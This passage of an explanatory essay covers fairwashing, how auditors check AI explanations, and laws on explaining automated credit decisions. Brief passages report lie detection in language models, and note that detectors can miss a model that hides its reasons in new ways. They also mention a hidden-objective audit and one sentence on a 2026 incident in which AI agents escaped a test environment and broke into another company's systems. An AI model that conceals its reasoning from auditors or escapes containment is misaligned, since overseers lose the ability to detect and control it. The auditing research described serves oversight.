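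A correct explanation of an honest model can also be uninformative. If LIME's copies of the woman who earns £80,000 all have incomes within a few thousand pounds of hers, the bank would approve every one of them, man or woman. Because the decision never changes, LIME gives both features a weight of zero. Yadav and colleagues call such explanations vacuous. Their remedy, BorderLIME, searches in several random directions from the applicant until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point found. The resulting explanation is more informative, but it applies to a point that may be far from the applicant's own situation.

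### Access to the model's inner layers

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from more access. They trained neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see.

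The first task was to estimate the parity gap of small classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can trust those outputs mostly needs more queries.

In the second task, the auditor couldn't trust the outputs. For each query, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar input on the other side of the decision threshold. The auditing network had to separate these responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues scored the network by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

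An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. The table shows how much each further level of access added on average.

| Additional access | Average gain in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| The model's raw score | 0.08 |
| The hidden layer closest to the output | 0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| The hidden layer closest to the input | 0.05 |

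The layer closest to the input probably helps because it still contains details of what the developer actually fed into the model, and these don't match the auditor's query. Even with all layers, the gains bring the average to only about 0.69. The classifiers were also very small, with five input features each. The developer passed on genuine activations from the wrong input, so a developer who edited them to fit the query might be harder to catch.

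The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.98.

These results were for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on, in which the model was prompted to deceive. On new kinds of lie, the average score of auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds more access made the results worse. A lie detector that performs very well in testing may therefore miss a model that conceals its reasons in some other way.

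### Weights, training data and logs

Goyal and colleagues leave it to future work to test what auditors gain from access to weights, training data or records of real use. They cite a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

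With the weights, an auditor can run the model without the company's involvement, so the company can't recognise the queries, alter the answers or block the auditor for asking too many. The auditor can therefore trust the results of switching applicants' gender, at least for the model that the company supplied. The auditor could also use the training data to supply SHAP's background records, learn which combinations of features are realistic, and look for a spurious feature that an explanation might miss.

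Neither of these shows that the bank uses the same model for its customers. To check that, the auditor needs production logs of the applications the bank received and the decisions it made. The auditor can then rerun a random sample of logged applications on the supplied weights. If the bank's real model decided 5% of cases differently, a sample of 59 applications would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This works only if the model always gives the same answer to the same application, which many language models don't, and if the auditor has the correct version for each date. The bank could also falsify its logs, so the auditor would want to compare some entries with the letters that applicants received.

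Auditors seldom get this much access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

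## Has fairwashing happened in practice, and what do laws on explanations require?

There is little public evidence of fairwashing outside the laboratory, because auditors rarely have enough access to catch a company that fakes its explanations. In the experiments on LIME, SHAP and gradient explanations, the researchers built the deceptive models themselves. Their results show that such manipulation works, but not that any company has deliberately used it on customers or regulators. Volkswagen's diesel software is evidence that a large company may build a product that detects when it is being tested, but that software hid exhaust emissions rather than the reasons for a decision.

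The closest real cases to fairwashing are explanations that Facebook gave its users, which were incomplete, and explanations of a credit score in Austria, which were apparently wrong. Nobody has shown that either company meant to deceive.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an ad. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), tested the explanations by buying ads, so they knew whom each ad targeted. They aimed 135 campaigns at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that recorded ads and their explanations. 96 campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the team collected 254 explanations from 14 people.

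| What the researchers targeted | Campaigns | What the explanation mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or three attributes at once | 79 | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type | 23 | The more common one |
| Attributes of different types | 61 | Demographics first, then interests, then contact lists, then behaviour |
| People without a certain attribute | 3 | Nothing about the exclusion |
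| An attribute from Acxiom, a data broker | 3 | Acxiom, but not the attribute |
| No particular location | 65 | The user's own location, as a possible reason |

Some campaigns appear in more than one row. The explanation suggested something untrue only in the last row. Facebook worded it as a possibility ("there may be other reasons"), so Andreou and colleagues call it misleading rather than incorrect. They don't believe Facebook did this intentionally, and suspect the system filled in the user's location whenever the advertiser left the location blank.

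The omissions are more useful to someone who wants to hide something. Suppose a lender targets people interested in both debt advice and video games. If video games are the more common interest, Facebook's explanation will mention only those. The explanation will be true, but the user won't learn that the lender was looking for people interested in debt advice. A bank that uses both income and gender to make a decision but mentions only income misleads its applicants in the same way. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads, before users see them.

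Facebook also had a page that listed what it had inferred about each user. Andreou and colleagues collected 9,929 explanations for these inferences, and 97% were too vague to show which action had led to the inference. For example, Facebook might tell a user that they had clicked on an ad related to an interest, but not which ad. Advertisers had targeted 24 of the 35 people in the wider study using attributes that never appeared on the page.

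The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers. Such a small group is enough to prove that the explanations left things out, but not to measure how often this happened across Facebook. The results also describe an old version, because Facebook announced changes in March 2019. The button explained only the advertiser's choices, not the auction that decides which of many eligible ads a person sees, so the study provides little evidence about how well Facebook could explain its own algorithms.

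### A credit score that contradicted the refusal

The Austrian case is closer to the loan example. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, when she asked how the assessment worked, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing.

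A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts". If so, the calculation explained to her hadn't led to the refusal. The judgment contains no claim that anyone intended this. In the judgment, the discrepancy is still unproven, and one possibility is that the company had simply not given her the profile it made for the phone operator.

The contradiction was unusually easy to see because a very good score doesn't fit with a refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score with an equally inaccurate explanation, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

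### Rare or unseen?

Deliberate attacks on explanation methods are probably rare. A company that wants to hide something usually has simpler options. It can give a vague reason, choose a convenient true one, or refuse to say more because the details are trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet tried to do. An attack like the one on SHAP also requires engineers to build a detector and a harmless rule, and the code could later become evidence against the company.

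But many cases could exist without anyone noticing. Andreou and colleagues could check Facebook's explanations only because they could buy ads and so knew how those ads were targeted. A loan applicant has no comparable way to check a lender's explanation. If 100 companies manipulated their explanations and each had a 1% chance of exposure, there would be a 37% chance that none was exposed. Even when someone finds a false explanation, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate.

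The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't manipulate explanations. The two real cases suggest that explanations can fail people through omission or carelessness, without the sophisticated methods researchers have developed.

### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues noted that it was unclear how much explanation this required. The phrase "right to an explanation" appears only in an introductory recital, which doesn't have the same legal force as the regulation's articles.

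On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company therefore can't comply by giving a plausible account of a different procedure. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described, it has to explain how it reached the real result.

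The explanation also has to be short and understandable. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The judgment suggests that a national court might accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual.

This leaves some room for selective explanations, such as the bank truthfully telling the woman on £30,000 that she would have got the loan with a higher income. But under the judgment, people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If the bank used her gender but mentioned only her income, it would probably not meet that requirement.

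She would still have trouble proving it. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the applicant needed much more than an explanation in order to check it:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

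The last item would let her see whether the company had treated other people the same way. The EU court did not require companies to disclose everything on this list in every case. If a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

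The procedure can take years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then refused to act because it considered that the company had done its duty, although the company had provided nothing new. The EU judgment came more than five years after the original decision, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

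### The EU AI Act

The GDPR right may not help an applicant if a bank employee makes the final decision with a model's advice. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

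That wording does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate. A court could interpret "meaningful" as the EU court did for the GDPR, since a false explanation would be of little use. But "main elements" could give a bank more freedom to leave something out, particularly if it argued that gender had affected only a few borderline cases.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The final text of the amendments from the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves the date for Article 86 unchanged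 but postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027.

In December 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but the high-risk classification it depends on does not yet apply. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet, so it owes nobody an explanation under the Act.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer for an explanation. When a system is already in use before the high-risk rules start, the Act will cover its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one lawfully marketed unit exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that introduced its loan model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned it might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Systems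 intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### US rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the main rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), the federal regulator for consumer finance, announced that this duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms, and that explanations must be "specific and accurate".

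The announcement accompanied the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary, a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too opaque for even the lender to identify its reasons for refusing credit. On this reading, a bank that can't find out why its model refuses people shouldn't use it for credit decisions.

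The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. But applicants and state regulators can no longer cite the circular as the CFPB's current position on black-box models, and a lender may feel freer to rely on a rough post-hoc explanation.

The same Act prohibits discrimination by sex, so a bank that discriminates has a strong motive to lie about its reasons. If it told the woman on £30,000 that her gender had counted against her, it would be admitting in writing that it broke the law. "Insufficient income" is a much safer reason to give, and it is also partly true.

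The three sets of rules differ in who can examine an explanation and what can happen if it is false:

| Law | Who can check the explanation | Possible consequences if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Data-protection authorities and courts, including when the details are trade secrets | An order to give a proper explanation, compensation for the applicant, fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | National market surveillance authorities, from which equality bodies can request documents | Penalties set by each member state |
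| US credit rules | Regulators, and courts when an applicant sues | Damages, enforcement by regulators |

The AI Omnibus also allows fines for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the AI Office, an EU body. But the AI Office mainly supervises large online platforms and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A bank's loan model would usually fall under national authorities.

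### Can explanations work between opponents?

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the purposes of these laws when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. An explanation is supposed to help people trust a system, contest a decision or get a better result next time. It can do this only if it is true, and a bank that expects its decision to be challenged has no incentive to reveal anything that would help the challenger.

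They compare this with trust between people. We come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly turn out to be right, and an expert who wants to keep our trust has a reason to be honest. A bank has no such reason if the applicant never deals with it again or can't test what it told her.

A dishonest bank may not have to lie to get more convenient explanations. It could pick whichever ordinary model gives them and truthfully say that the model was a standard choice. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues compared two ordinary models with similar accuracy, 76% and 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second.

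They also think that checking an explanation makes it redundant, because checking requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that could test for discrimination directly.

This is convincing for examiners, but less so for applicants, who usually can't query anything. An explanation is often the only information they have, and it can still help them find grounds for a complaint. The Austrian applicant could point to a contradiction only because the company had given her an account of its assessment.

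Legal liability is the main argument that a bank has an incentive to be honest. An explanation puts the bank's stated reasons in writing, so a court can later compare them with the model. If a false statement can lead to damages and fines, honesty may be cheaper even for a bank that doesn't care about its applicants.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false explanation saves the bank £1 million in compensation claims, but costs it £5 million in total if someone proves it false. The bank still profits on average from lying if the chance of proof is below 20%. Raising the total cost to £20 million lowers that threshold to 5%. Larger fines can therefore make up for weak audits to some extent, but not if proof is practically impossible.

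Liability also deters false statements much more effectively than selective ones. A bank that invents a reason takes a clear legal risk, but if it says that a higher income would have changed the decision and leaves out gender, it can argue that everything it said was correct and that the law didn't require it to list every factor. The European requirement that companies say which personal data they used helps because it makes some omissions violations.

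### Readable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. If a bank makes decisions with a short list of rules, it can publish the list itself, so there is no separate explanation to manipulate.

Publishing the real model would also let applicants do some of the auditing. A bank can dismiss mismatches between a surrogate and its decisions as simplification, but not if it says that the published rules make the decisions. Suppose a company claimed that LaundryML's rule list for the Adult Income data was its real model. The list disagreed with the black box in 9.2% of cases, so if 50 randomly chosen people applied it to their own data, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them got a different answer from the company's.

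Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, and see them as the only solution if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to companies that use black boxes. But in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested readable models against a dishonest provider. They also warn that banning black boxes could hold back innovation.

A readable model can still discriminate through proxies, which people often miss. Many readable models can be about equally accurate, so publishing the one the bank chose doesn't reveal any fairer ones it rejected.

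Some useful models are also too complex for people to follow. A rule list may work well for loan applications with 20 columns of data, but it can't easily replace a language model that processes whole résumés. Even a weighted sum becomes hard to follow once it has hundreds of terms. Under the 2025 judgment, a company that disclosed such a formula would still owe the applicant a simpler explanation.
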